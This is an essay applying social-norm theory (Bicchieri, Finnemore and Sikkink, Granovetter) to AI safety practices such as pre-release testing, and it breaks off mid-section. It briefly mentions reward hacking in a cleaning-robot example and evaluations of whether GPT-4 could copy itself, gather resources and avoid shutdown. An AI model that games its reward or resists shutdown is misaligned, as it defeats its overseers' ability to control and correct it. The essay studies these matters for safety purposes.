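# How safety norms spread among machine learning researchers

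## What a social norm is, and which safety norms are in question

Machine learning researchers build computer systems that learn from data. Some fear that the most capable systems could do severe harm because people misuse them or fail to control them. This fear has led to several practices: testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, writing down the harms a piece of research might cause, warning the public, and turning down work that seems too risky. A safety norm is an informal rule among researchers in favour of one of these practices.

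Fear about AI can spread among researchers without safety practices spreading too. A researcher can worry for years, know clearly what she ought to do, and still do nothing, and so can a thousand of her colleagues. Social scientists have documented this pattern outside AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011, revised 2023) describes decades of studies in which people's opinions poorly predicted their conduct. In the 1960s, Warner and DeFleur found that racial discrimination depended most on people's beliefs about what society thinks one should do, and less on their own views. In a 1972 study by Dawes, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be.

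The number of worried researchers is therefore a poor predictor of how many will act. A better prediction would also take into account what researchers think their colleagues do and would approve of.

### Two groups of researchers

The term ML researcher covers two groups. The first is people who publish machine learning research, mostly at a few large conferences. They number in the tens of thousands and work in universities, institutes and companies all over the world. The second is people who do technical work at AI companies. The most important of these for safety norms are the technical staff of frontier companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which train the most capable models. This group is much smaller, and some of its members also publish, so the two overlap.

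They need separate treatment because a norm always belongs to a particular set of people. When making a decision, a person cares about the conduct and approval of only some people, whom Cristina Bicchieri (2017) calls the person's reference network in *Diagnosing Norms*, the first chapter of *Norms in the Wild*. Her examples include favela residents in Brazil, who punish theft within their own group but not theft from outsiders. For an assistant professor of computer science, the network might be her co-authors, the anonymous reviewers of her papers and whoever will decide on her tenure. For an engineer at a frontier company, it is more likely to be his team, his managers and his counterparts at rival firms.

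The two also differ in what they can do. An academic author can describe the risks of her method in a paper, but she has no unreleased frontier model to test. The engineer may have access to one, but also a confidentiality agreement and shares in the company. So we can learn little about frontier staff from a survey of conference authors, or about the field from a run of resignations at one company.

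### Bicchieri's definition, clause by clause

Bicchieri is a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania who has worked on norms since the early 1990s. *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, a paper on experimental method, describes her framework as the currently dominant one. Her short definition of a social norm, in *Diagnosing Norms*, is a rule that people prefer to follow on condition that they believe that most of their reference network follows it and that most of their reference network thinks they ought to follow it.

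The fuller version comes from *The Rules We Live By* (2006), the opening chapter of her earlier book *The Grammar of Society*. Take a population P, a type of situation S, and a rule R for how to behave in it. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P consists of people who meet two conditions:

1. They know that the rule exists and that it applies to situations of type S.
2. They prefer to follow it in those situations provided that (a) they believe enough of P follows it, and either (b) they believe enough of P expects them to follow it, or (b′) they believe enough of P expects them to follow it, wants them to, and may reward or punish them.

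Take as R the rule that a company tests a powerful model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

The knowledge condition ties the rule to a kind of situation, which leaves room for evasion. Bicchieri cites Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who still recognised a duty to return favours. They mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and put them in debt. A company would be doing something similar if it labelled a new model a minor update so that the testing rule would not apply. That would be evidence that the norm exists, because people rarely go to such trouble to avoid a rule they think nobody cares about.

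Bicchieri's theory centres on conditional preferences. By a preference she means a disposition to choose something, all things considered, so an engineer can find safety testing tedious and still prefer to do it. The preference is conditional because he would no longer prefer to test if he came to believe that other companies had stopped testing, or that nobody expected him to test.

Clause (a) is about empirical expectations, which are beliefs about what others in the group do. People usually form them by watching others. When the behaviour is private, they have to infer it from its visible effects, and they can be wrong for a long time. Bicchieri's example is a norm against premarital sex, which people can appear to follow for years if couples take precautions. Testing inside a company is also private. Outsiders see the report and have to guess at the work behind it, so they could keep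 believing that everyone tests thoroughly even if much of the testing is not thorough.

Clause (b) is about normative expectations, which are beliefs about what others think one ought to do. This "ought" must express an obligation. Bicchieri's friends may think she ought to diet, but they would not punish her for failing to. Similarly, a colleague's view that a company would be wise to test because lawsuits are expensive is business advice, not a claim that the company is obliged to test.

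Sanctions appear only in (b′), as a possibility. They are informal and range from gossip to ostracism. Some people comply because they fear sanctions, and others because they want to please. Bicchieri adds a third group, who comply because they find the expectation reasonable and would feel they owed an explanation if they ignored it. Only this last motive still works when nobody is watching, so she concludes that a norm survives anonymity only if enough people have this motive.

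One more element is easy to miss. Bicchieri restricts social norms to situations in which people gain by cooperating but each is tempted not to. Suppose that testing delays a release by some weeks, and that a company which skips it takes customers from a rival which does not. Then the choice has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, and on her analysis a norm changes how the players rank the outcomes:

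| The company | Its rival | Rank with no norm | Rank for a norm follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| tests | tests | 2nd | 1st |
| tests | skips | 4th | 4th |
| skips | tests | 1st | 3rd |
| skips | skips | 3rd | 2nd |

Without a norm, skipping the test is the better choice whatever the rival does, but a norm follower does better to match the rival. When both follow the norm, both testing and both skipping are stable outcomes. They can get stuck skipping, the worse outcome, because each expects the other to skip. This partly explains how researchers can share a worry for years without acting on it.

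A company that follows the norm may not know whether its rival does too. Suppose the rival follows the norm and tests with probability p, and otherwise skips testing. Suppose also that the company scores the outcome 4 if both test, 3 if both skip, 2 if only the rival tests and 1 if only the company tests. Testing is then worth 4p + (1 − p) on average and skipping is worth 2p + 3(1 − p), so testing is better when p is above one half. The scores are arbitrary, and other scores would move this cutoff. Real people differ in how many others they need to see acting before they act, which the literature calls a person's threshold.

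Bicchieri leaves "enough" open for the same reason: how much compliance a norm needs is an empirical matter and varies from norm to norm. In *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices*, Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang (2014) suggest thinking of "enough" as at least a majority.

Under this definition, a social norm can exist in a group where hardly anyone follows it, which matters a great deal for AI safety. The definition covers conditional followers, people who would follow the rule if their conditions held. At any given time, only some of them believe those conditions hold, and only they follow the rule.

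Bicchieri calls the definition a rational reconstruction. She thinks most compliance is automatic and does not claim that people run through these clauses in their heads. Guala (2017), in *Review of Cristina Bicchieri's Norms in the wild*, goes further and argues that habit and situational cues probably explain everyday compliance entirely, and that expectations matter mainly when somebody breaks a rule or tries to change it. That seems right about queues and no-smoking signs, but it applies less to safety norms, which are new enough that a researcher deciding whether to speak up probably wonders what her colleagues will think.

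### Patterns that resemble norms

Widespread behaviour is weak evidence of a norm, because people can do the same thing for different reasons. As a rough test in fieldwork, Bicchieri recommends asking people what they would do if most of their reference network did otherwise.

| Pattern | Why people keep to it | Example among ML researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Common habit | It meets a need of their own | Saving copies of a model during a long training run |
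| Convention | They want to match what others do | Using the same file formats |
| Private moral conviction | They think it right whatever others do | Refusing all weapons work |
| Shared opinion | Nothing to keep to; it is a view, and people may never act on it | Agreeing in a survey that AI could do grave harm |
| Written rule | A formal penalty follows if they break it | Completing a compulsory checklist |
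| Social norm | Others do it and think one ought to | Crediting the earlier work one builds on |

A researcher would keep saving copies of her model even if everyone else stopped, just as people would keep using umbrellas, but she would drop a file format as soon as her collaborators did. Swedish drivers did the equivalent on 3 September 1967, when the whole country switched from driving on the left to driving on the right and nobody wanted to stay on the left.

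Conventions are one kind of what Bicchieri calls descriptive norms, patterns that rest on empirical expectations alone. Imitation is another, and it is harder to distinguish from a social norm. She notes that portfolio managers tend to make similar choices because a bad year looks less bad if everyone had one. Similarly, a company might publish a safety report because its rivals do and it doesn't want to stand out. To tell whether the company is following a social norm, we would need to know whether it also thinks its peers would consider it wrong not to publish.

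Self-interest can produce the same behaviour without any regard to others, which Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang call a rational response. If a dangerous product would ruin a company, the company has reason to test it regardless of what other companies do. People can also have reason to follow a written rule regardless of what others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a ban on naked sunbathing. People who obey it only to avoid the penalty have a decisive reason to obey, whether or not other bathers do.

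People often follow the same practice for different reasons. The review of *Norms in the Wild* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews uses the example of handwashing. Some people wash their hands to protect themselves and would do it even alone on an island, while others do it partly because people around them do it and expect it. Pre-release testing probably also has both kinds of motive, and their proportions matter for anyone who wants more of it. Bicchieri and colleagues argue that changing incentives changes a rational response, whereas a norm changes only when the people in a reference network change their behavior together.

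### Four candidate norms

The speaking norm is the candidate rule that a researcher may, or should, voice concern about severe risks in public. Nobody can comply with a permission, so the evidence for "may" would be the absence of an opposite rule, meaning that researchers who speak publicly keep their standing and those who have not spoken expect that they would keep theirs. The evidence for "should" would be that researchers expect disapproval for staying quiet, so that worried researchers who had said nothing would feel they had to explain their silence. Either version is hard to observe because a worried person who keeps silent looks exactly like an unworried one.

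The disclosure norm is that authors state the foreseeable harms of their work in the paper itself. Compliance with this norm is the easiest of the four to count because the statements appear in the papers. But some conferences have required such statements, so including one may reflect that rule rather than a norm. Better evidence would come from venues with no requirement, if authors there included the statement anyway, reviewers complained when it was missing, and authors admitted that they would stop including it if everyone else did.

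The candidate testing norm is that companies test powerful models for dangerous abilities before release and publish the results. A company can obey half of it by testing without publishing. The relevant reference network is small, perhaps the leaders and safety staff of a few firms. If the norm exists, then when a company skips the test, we should expect its own staff to object, people at other firms to criticise it as having done wrong, and the company to offer an excuse. How the other firms then act is also evidence. Bicchieri suggests looking at how people justify a breach, because someone who defends an unfair choice by saying that others are unfair too has shown that their fairness was conditional. A company that dropped its tests and pointed to a rival would likewise show that its testing depended on what its rivals did.

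The most demanding candidate is the restraint norm, under which researchers decline or slow work, or support slowing it, when the risk is too high. Seeing others comply may not help much here. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* makes the general point that when following a norm means giving something up, believing that others follow it also gives people an incentive to free-ride, so compliance must depend partly on believing that others think one ought to follow it. If most companies slowed down, the one that did not would gain the most. One would therefore want to see researchers who carry on meet disapproval from people whose opinion they value. Compliance itself is hard to see because it consists of work that nobody did, and a project can fail to happen for many reasons.

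Taken at face value, statements such as "we would slow down if our competitors did" express a preference that depends on what others do, which by itself could support only a descriptive norm. For a social norm of restraint, the speakers' choice would also have to depend on whether they believe others think they ought to slow down, and the statement doesn't show that it does. Speakers also give up nothing by making such a statement as long as they are confident that their competitors will not slow down. The same caution applies to survey answers about what one would do, and *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* warns more generally that eliciting people's beliefs about a norm is not enough to measure the norm.

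### Three researchers

An engineer at a frontier company who tests every model she works on, and would keep testing if every other team stopped, has an unconditional preference for testing. Testing is a moral rule for her if she does it because she thinks releasing an unexamined model is wrong, and a habit if she merely finds it useful in her own work. In either case, Bicchieri would not count her among the conditional followers, whose number determines whether a social norm exists. She may still help create one, because colleagues who see her testing will revise their beliefs about what people do. For Bicchieri, the difference lies in the person's attitude, so the same rule can be a moral rule for one engineer and a social norm for another.

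A second researcher writes an ethics statement for his conference paper because he cannot submit the paper without one. He would write it even if he thought every other author left theirs blank, and he would stop if the organisers dropped the requirement. Because his behaviour depends on a formal rule, it is not evidence of a disclosure norm, however many authors behave the same way. If he also took care over the statement because he had noticed that other authors do, and because he thought reviewers would look down on a careless one, he would be following a social norm as well as a rule.

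The most interesting of the three is a researcher who is worried but says nothing because her colleagues seem unworried. Her silence has at least three possible explanations. She may conclude from their calm that her fears are probably exaggerated, in which case she is learning from others, as people do when they read product reviews. She may think that researchers ought to speak out but be unwilling to do it unless others do and would back her. She is then a conditional follower of the speaking norm whose conditions have not been met. Or she may expect colleagues to disapprove of anyone who speaks, in which case she is following a norm of silence.

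On Bicchieri's account, the norm of silence could be real even if none of those colleagues would disapprove. Her example is veiling. Many women may dislike the veil and see no obligation to wear it, but if each thinks the others wear it out of religious conviction, each will feel bound to wear it too. Social psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group misjudge what most members think.

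### The rival account

Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood would describe that last case differently. In *Explaining Norms* (2013), they define a norm as a cluster of normative attitudes, such as beliefs that people ought to do something and dispositions to blame those who do not. A principle is a norm in a group if and only if a significant proportion of the members hold such attitudes in its favour, and a significant proportion know that a significant proportion do. A norm can therefore exist even if nobody complies with it. On this view, norms serve to make people accountable by entitling them to make demands of one another.

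*Explaining Norms* supports this with counterexamples, several of which Gaus (2014) sets out in his review of the book. In one, a group of "Moldovans" all think it wrong to urinate in public pools and know that the others think so too, but they all do it anyway, each believing that the others don't. The argument is that they surely have a norm against it. This is a good objection to identifying norms with actual behaviour, but not to Bicchieri's clause (a), which requires only a belief that others comply, and the Moldovans have that belief. Another example, in which everyone follows a rule while secretly wishing not to, is meant to challenge her conditional preference requirement. It too loses much of its force, because by preference she means what people choose, not what they would enjoy.

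Southwood and Eriksson (2011), in *Norms and Conventions*, have a better case. Imagine a closeted lesbian who strongly wants to come out if other lesbians do, but does not think that she or anyone else must. She has a conditional desire but accepts no principle. A worried researcher could be in a similar position, relieved to speak freely once others did but seeing no duty to do so. Bicchieri can answer that such a person responds only to what others do, so the norm involved is descriptive rather than social. That answer is reasonable, but it leaves a disagreement about endorsement. Bicchieri holds that a social norm requires people to believe that others endorse the rule, whereas Brennan and his co-authors hold that a good many people must actually endorse it.

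Suppose every engineer at a company were like the one who tests regardless, testing out of moral conviction, and they all knew one another's views. For Bicchieri, the company would have no social norm of testing, even though everybody tests. For Brennan and his co-authors, it would have a norm, which they would class as moral because the engineers' judgement does not depend on existing practice. (Their standard example of a social norm is Oxford dons passing the port to the left, which the dons do partly because it is "the done thing".) If only one engineer held this view, there would be no norm of any kind on their account. Gaus complains that this leaves out the personal norms that other theorists regard as the heart of morality.

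The two views mostly agree about the man whose ethics statement was compulsory: he lacks the required attitude, so he adds nothing to a norm of disclosure. But *Explaining Norms* treats formal rules such as laws as one kind of norm, so the conference's requirement could itself be a norm if enough researchers support it and know that others do.

The accounts differ most over the silent researcher. Suppose that most of her colleagues privately think researchers should speak out, and that each would do so if they believed the others did and thought one ought to, but that none of them knows this about the rest. For Bicchieri, a norm of speaking out exists but nobody follows it. For Brennan and his co-authors, it does not exist yet, because the colleagues don't know what the others think, though a well-publicised survey could tell them. The accounts also disagree about the norm of silence. If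 nobody actually disapproves of speaking out, then for Brennan and his co-authors there is no such norm, only a widespread mistaken belief that there is one, whereas for Bicchieri the norm exists and people follow it.

Dietrich and Spiekermann disagree with both sides. Their paper *What are social norms?* (2026) holds that people make norms by communicating support for them, as when neighbours at a meeting nod at the suggestion that noise should stop at ten. On this view, attitudes are causes or effects of the process and do not constitute the norm. They imagine a group whose members all dream, independently, that the others expect some behaviour, and who wake up expecting it and doing it. An account built on attitudes and practice would count this as a norm, which they think is absurd. On their view, the silent researcher's colleagues have no speaking norm until enough of them have expressed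 support for one where others can notice. They also deny that an order from above creates a social norm, even if everyone obeys it, and the compulsory ethics statement fits that description fairly well.

Gaus defends Bicchieri's definition by arguing that social scientists should judge a definition by what it helps to explain, and that hers has led to surprising predictions that experiments confirmed. That is a good reason to prefer it for studying ML researchers, who can also be asked about each of its parts separately: what they do, what they think others do, and what they think others would say. The attitude account is still useful for studying silence. If a worried researcher learns that her colleagues really do disapprove of public warnings, she will have even more reason to keep quiet, but learning that they don't might be enough to get her to speak.

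## How a norm starts, spreads and becomes routine

Political scientists who study relations between states have a well-known account of where norms come from. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) drew on histories of women's suffrage, the laws of war and other campaigns, and concluded that successful norms pass through a "life cycle" of emergence, cascade and internalisation.

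Finnemore and Sikkink define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. They look for evidence of a norm in how people justify their actions, so that they can measure it separately from the behaviour they want it to explain. For example, American officials have explained at length why the United States must keep land mines in South Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink take this as a sign that the officials recognise a norm against mines, because otherwise the officials would not need to explain the decision.

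### The three stages

Norms begin with norm entrepreneurs, people or organisations that set out to establish a new norm. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, helped found the Red Cross and campaigned for a treaty protecting wounded soldiers and medical staff after his experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859. Finnemore and Sikkink find it hard to explain the motives of such people without empathy, altruism or commitment to an idea. Entrepreneurs work by persuading others, largely by finding words that name and dramatise a problem, which sociologists call framing. They always face existing norms. Dunant had to win over commanders who saw captured doctors as spoils of war, and the suffragettes broke windows and chained themselves to fences because the standard of proper behaviour was part of what they opposed.

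Entrepreneurs also need a platform, an organisation that gives them information and access to influential people. Some build their own, as Dunant did. Others use an existing organisation, whose staff then affect which norms it promotes. At the World Bank, economists resisted norms about meeting basic human needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits.

In a cascade, each adoption makes the next more likely. States that have adopted the norm, together with international organisations and campaign networks, put pressure on the rest through praise, censure and sometimes money. Governments can give in without believing in the norm, because they want legitimacy (including with their own citizens), because they want to belong, and because leaders like to be well thought of.

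At the end of the cascade, people stop arguing about the norm and follow it almost automatically. Hardly anyone now debates whether women should vote, for example. Much of this compliance comes from habit and from professional training, which teaches people to value some things above others, as medical schools teach doctors to value life. An internalised norm is powerful but hard to detect, because people rarely discuss it.

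Many norms never get that far. Skilled norm entrepreneurs are evidently not enough, since many of the people who organised for women's suffrage and against slavery also ran an international temperance campaign that failed.

### One third of states, and which ones

A tipping point, the level of adoption beyond which adoption continues by itself, separates a norm's emergence from its cascade. A critical mass is a committed group large enough to bring most of the others with it. Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that a norm rarely tips before one third of states have adopted it. Women's suffrage took 82 years from the Seneca Falls conference of 1848 to reach twenty states, about a third of those that existed in 1930. Some 48 more states followed in the next twenty years, roughly ten times the earlier rate. About 60 states, close to a third, had backed a ban on land mines by May 1997, and 124 had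 joined the treaty by December.

That is a rough minimum, taken from two norms that succeeded. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody has a theory of why norms tip or can predict when one will. Some of the countries that adopted women's suffrage later were also new states, writing their first constitutions when it was already common elsewhere.

The history of women's suffrage shows a more useful sign that a norm has passed its tipping point, which is a change in why states adopt it. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but afterwards countries did so without any such pressure.

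Some adopters also matter more than others. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. France and Britain, which gave their support in mid-1997, were critical to the land mine treaty because they produced mines. South Africa under Nelson Mandela was critical because of its moral standing. A norm can cascade without every critical state and still fall short of its purpose. The land mine norm spread even though the United States refused to sign the treaty, but the American mines stayed where they were.

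### From states to researchers and companies

States are easy to count and few appear or vanish in a decade, but the population of machine learning researchers is large and grows fast, which makes it hard for a norm to keep the same share of followers. Suppose 30% of 10,000 researchers follow a norm, the field doubles, and only 10% of the newcomers follow it. The share falls to 20% even though nobody has abandoned the norm. Its survival then depends heavily on who trains the newcomers.

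The one-third estimate has the opposite problem when applied to frontier companies. There are only four or five of them, so a third is between one and two companies, and the estimate is almost useless. The idea of a critical state applies much better. If testing is meant to keep dangerous models from reaching the public unexamined, every company able to build such a model is critical, and a pledge signed by a hundred small firms cannot make up for one frontier company that ignores it.

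The pressures on states also have counterparts in machine learning. A company's staff play the part of a domestic movement, and its customers, recruits and investors play the part of citizens. Academics seek legitimacy from reviewers and hiring committees and, unlike states, can also move to an employer whose norms they prefer.

The biggest change is that governments can compel companies. Finnemore and Sikkink wrote about a world in which nobody can compel a powerful state, so such a state's compliance is some evidence that it accepts a norm. A law may complete a norm's spread among companies, but their compliance is then as weak a sign of acceptance as a compulsory ethics statement.

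Finnemore and Sikkink also report a claim by Keck and Sikkink that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and the causal chain leading to that harm is short. A photograph of a child injured by a landmine is enough to make the case against landmines. People who fear severe harm from AI have mostly had to argue about systems that did not exist yet and defend a causal chain with many disputed steps.

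### The first entrepreneurs of AI safety

The first people to campaign about existential risk from AI were largely outside machine learning. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field of AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who analysed highly capable AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Both worked at institutes set up for this research, Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. The institutes gave them time and colleagues, but little standing with people who trained neural networks.

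Conferences and grants brought the two groups together. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit based in Boston, held a conference in Puerto Rico that *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) treats as a landmark. The institute then chose 37 research teams to share about $7 million from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, according to its announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Such grants let researchers work on safety without giving up an academic career. Open Philanthropy also recruited machine learning researchers at OpenAI, Google Brain and Stanford as technical advisers, people whom other researchers would take seriously. The Center for Human-Compatible AI launched in August 2016. According to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), by 2021 safety workshops were held regularly at NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI, three of the large AI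 conferences, but the field still had no independent conference.

Newcomers now have an established way in. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians into the field, points to MATS and SPAR, two programmes that pair beginners with mentors for a first research project, and to a list of funders that includes Britain's AI Security Institute. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 study by Ahmed and colleagues, follows an imagined student along a similar path. She joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, argues on web forums, chooses her career based on those discussions and ends up building language models at a company. By then she has acquired a set of beliefs and a reference network of people who think safety matters and whose approval she wants.

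This is an effective way to make a norm strong in a small group, but it may work less well outside that group. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites Ahmed and colleagues' worry that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and could become a monoculture. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that in building their own intellectual ecosystem, these researchers lost some of academia's strengths along with its problems. If a professor of computer vision sees safety practices as another group's customs, then on Bicchieri's account she has no reason to follow them, however large that group is.

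### Restating the worry as machine learning

In June 2016, researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley released the most influential attempt to close that gap, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). The paper is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. This definition covers both a superintelligent machine with the wrong goal and a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase.

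"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" explains most of its ideas through the example of a cleaning robot. The robot's designers may give it the wrong objective, so that it breaks a vase because nobody told it not to (a negative side effect) or covers its camera so that it can't see any mess (reward hacking). They may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often, as when the robot would have to ask about every object before throwing it away (the problem of scalable oversight). The robot may also do harm while learning, by trying a wet mop on an electrical socket (unsafe exploration) or by using in an office the harsh chemicals that worked in a factory (distributional shift).

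For each problem in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues reviewed earlier work and proposed experiments. On distributional shift, they discussed standard statistical tools and suggested training a speech recogniser that could detect when it was uncertain about noisy or accented recordings. A doctoral student could work on that and publish the result without holding any view about superintelligence. Some of the ideas still came from earlier advocates of safety research. The paper describes reward hacking as a generalisation of "wireheading", which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had studied, and notes that others had informally discussed side effects as "low impact agents".

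*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also kept its distance from Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's institutes, placing them in a "futurist community" whose work it described as more philosophical than its own. It said that one need not invoke extreme scenarios to discuss accidents productively. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most previous discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and added that machine learning researchers had already thought quite a bit about most of the paper's five problems. The groups nevertheless had close ties. The paper's acknowledgements credit a Future of Life Institute grant for supporting Paul Christiano, one of its authors. Karnofsky (2016), in a blog post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, disclosed that four of the paper's authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy.

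Finnemore and Sikkink expect norm entrepreneurs to dramatise an issue. Amodei and colleagues avoided drama, which suited machine learning researchers because they already had a norm of respecting precise problems and measurable progress. Safety could gain acceptance under that norm without challenging it. Ten years later, *Math for AI safety* takes the same approach, urging mathematicians to choose a problem whose language "already feels like home".

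The paper's effect is harder to judge. By one automated count, safety papers made up 0.3% of those accepted at three leading conferences in 2019, 1% in 2022, 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% at the first two conferences of 2026. Most of the growth came at least seven years after the paper, when language models had made its problems visible to anyone with a browser. Working on a safety topic also doesn't satisfy any of the four candidate norms. A researcher can spend a career on distributional shift without warning anybody, disclosing a harm or declining a project. Framing the work so that people can study a danger without mentioning it may even make them more comfortable staying silent.

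### How testing spread

The testing norm has gone further through the life cycle than the other three, and several of the same people started it. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano had founded, test whether early versions could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid shutdown. OpenAI reported in its system card, the safety report published with the model, that these versions were ineffective at this. Two months later, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Shevlane and colleagues, urged developers to make such tests routine. Staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic helped write the paper, so the proposal came partly from inside the companies it would bind.

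Anthropic made testing a company rule in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a model showed a listed dangerous ability, the company would need stronger safeguards, and it promised to pause training if they were not ready. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was a norm entrepreneur already running a company whose support was critical, whereas Dunant was a banker who had to persuade military commanders.

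Later that May, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a Seoul summit hosted by South Korea and Britain. They promised to assess severe risks before deploying a model, to define thresholds of intolerable risk, to hold back any model they could not keep below those thresholds, and to publish a framework by the next summit in February 2025. The signatories included Samsung, Naver and an institute in Abu Dhabi, none of them known for staff campaigns about catastrophic risk. This resembles the spread of women's suffrage after 1930, when countries adopted the norm without domestic pressure, although here two governments had asked for the signatures and signing required no immediate action. METR, an evaluation group that grew out of the Alignment Research Center's testing team, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025, fewer than had signed.

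### Late reports and softer promises

Within a year of Seoul, companies began to comply less, mostly with the half of the norm that concerns publication. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published a model card, its version of a safety report, about three weeks later. It explained that the first release had been experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. This was plausible, since OpenAI had more capable models, but a company can also evade a rule by relabelling a model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card six weeks later.

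The reaction to Grok 4 is the best evidence that a norm existed. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible. He said he had hesitated to comment on a competitor and that his complaint was not about competition. A researcher at Anthropic made a similar criticism and pointed to what other leading companies did. Both researchers were saying that xAI had done wrong, not merely that it had been unwise. Still, they are only two critics, and both worked for rivals, which have other reasons to find fault.

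Companies also rewrote their frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and it removed persuasion from the abilities its framework tracks. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training if it could not guarantee adequate protections beforehand. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. In effect, both companies were saying that their restraint depended on what others did.

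### Internalised, or only required?

By then California had made part of the practice compulsory. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Because California largely holds companies to their own frameworks and does not prescribe particular tests or a pass mark, cautious legal departments have a reason to put less in them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

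A report that a company publishes in California in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of a norm. Companies' behaviour from 2023 to 2025 is better evidence, because no American law then required the reports. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic built teams to run these tests, and a practice with its own staff and budget tends to continue out of habit. Publication of the results varied much more from release to release. Running the tests is now close to routine at a few companies, and the law helps sustain publication. The testing norm is still not internalised by Finnemore and Sikkink's standard, which requires that compliance be almost automatic and that debate have ended.

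Machine learning also lacks one of the usual means of internalisation, the compulsory training and licensing through which medicine passes on its values. An engineer can join a frontier company without having studied how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and will pick up whatever norms the team already has.

### Dispute and decay

Critics of the life cycle argue that its last stage understates dispute. Wiener (2017), in *A Theory of Contestation*, holds that people go on disputing norms after adopting them, especially when their different backgrounds lead them to interpret the same words differently. She distinguishes simple objection, such as refusing to implement a norm, from critical engagement with what it should mean. People often disagree about how to turn a fundamental norm that everyone endorses into detailed procedures. She thinks that norms need regular dispute to work, and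 that everyone they affect should be able to take part.

*Norm internalisation revisited* (García Iommi, 2019) uses Wiener's theory to correct the life cycle model. It defines a norm as internalised when it has formal validity, social recognition and cultural validation among the people it concerns. Roughly, this means that the norm is written down, the group treats it as appropriate, and individuals personally accept it. People need not comply automatically, and they continue to argue about how to apply the norm. The testing norm does better by this standard. It has formal validity in California, and the response to Grok 4 shows some social recognition. Surveys would be needed to find out whether engineers at frontier companies privately think the norm is right.

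A harsher objection is that norms can disappear. In *Norm regress*, McKeown (2007) studied the prohibition of torture in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He argues that members of the Bush administration both broke the norm and tried to revise it, presenting torture as a necessary tool against terrorism, and that the most important proponent of one of the strongest international norms thus weakened it. García Iommi accepts the point and adds regression to the life cycle as a fourth stage. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist writing on the blog Duck of Minerva, was not persuaded by the case. She objected that McKeown relied on the apathy of the American public when the proper measure was the reaction of other states. But she endorsed his distinction between openly claiming that a norm no longer applies and violating it while denying the violation.

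These objections apply less to Finnemore and Sikkink than their critics sometimes imply. They say that many norms never reach a tipping point, and that new norms must compete with old ones. They did expect that writing a norm into specific rules would help it spread, by making clear what counts as a violation. In the case of testing, the written rules also created loopholes. Once a commitment applies to "frontier" models at "deployment", a company can argue that its model is not frontier or that an experimental release is not deployment.

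So the history of the testing norm mainly supports Wiener and García Iommi. Google and OpenAI disputed which models the rule covered and when a report was due, but they did not claim a right to release powerful models untested, which left the rule itself unchallenged. McKeown's objection fits the promise to stop, which Anthropic and others had attached to the tests. The company that had introduced this promise revised it openly, as McKeown would expect, while continuing to test its models and publish reports on their risks. The promise belongs more to the restraint norm than to the testing norm, and it was always more expensive to keep than the commitment to test.

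## Thresholds, cascades and critical mass

OpenAI and Anthropic both pointed to competitors when they weakened their promises of restraint, and many individual researchers will also act only if enough others do. The life cycle model describes how norms tip, but it doesn't explain why one group tips while a very similar group does not. The sociologist Mark Granovetter had already offered an explanation in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), and later work on tipping points still uses it.

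### One hundred researchers

Granovetter's main example is a riot, but he designed the model for any choice between two options whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many people choose each. A person's threshold is how many others must act before the benefits of acting outweigh the drawbacks for her. It is risky to be one of only a few strikers, for example, so he expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it.

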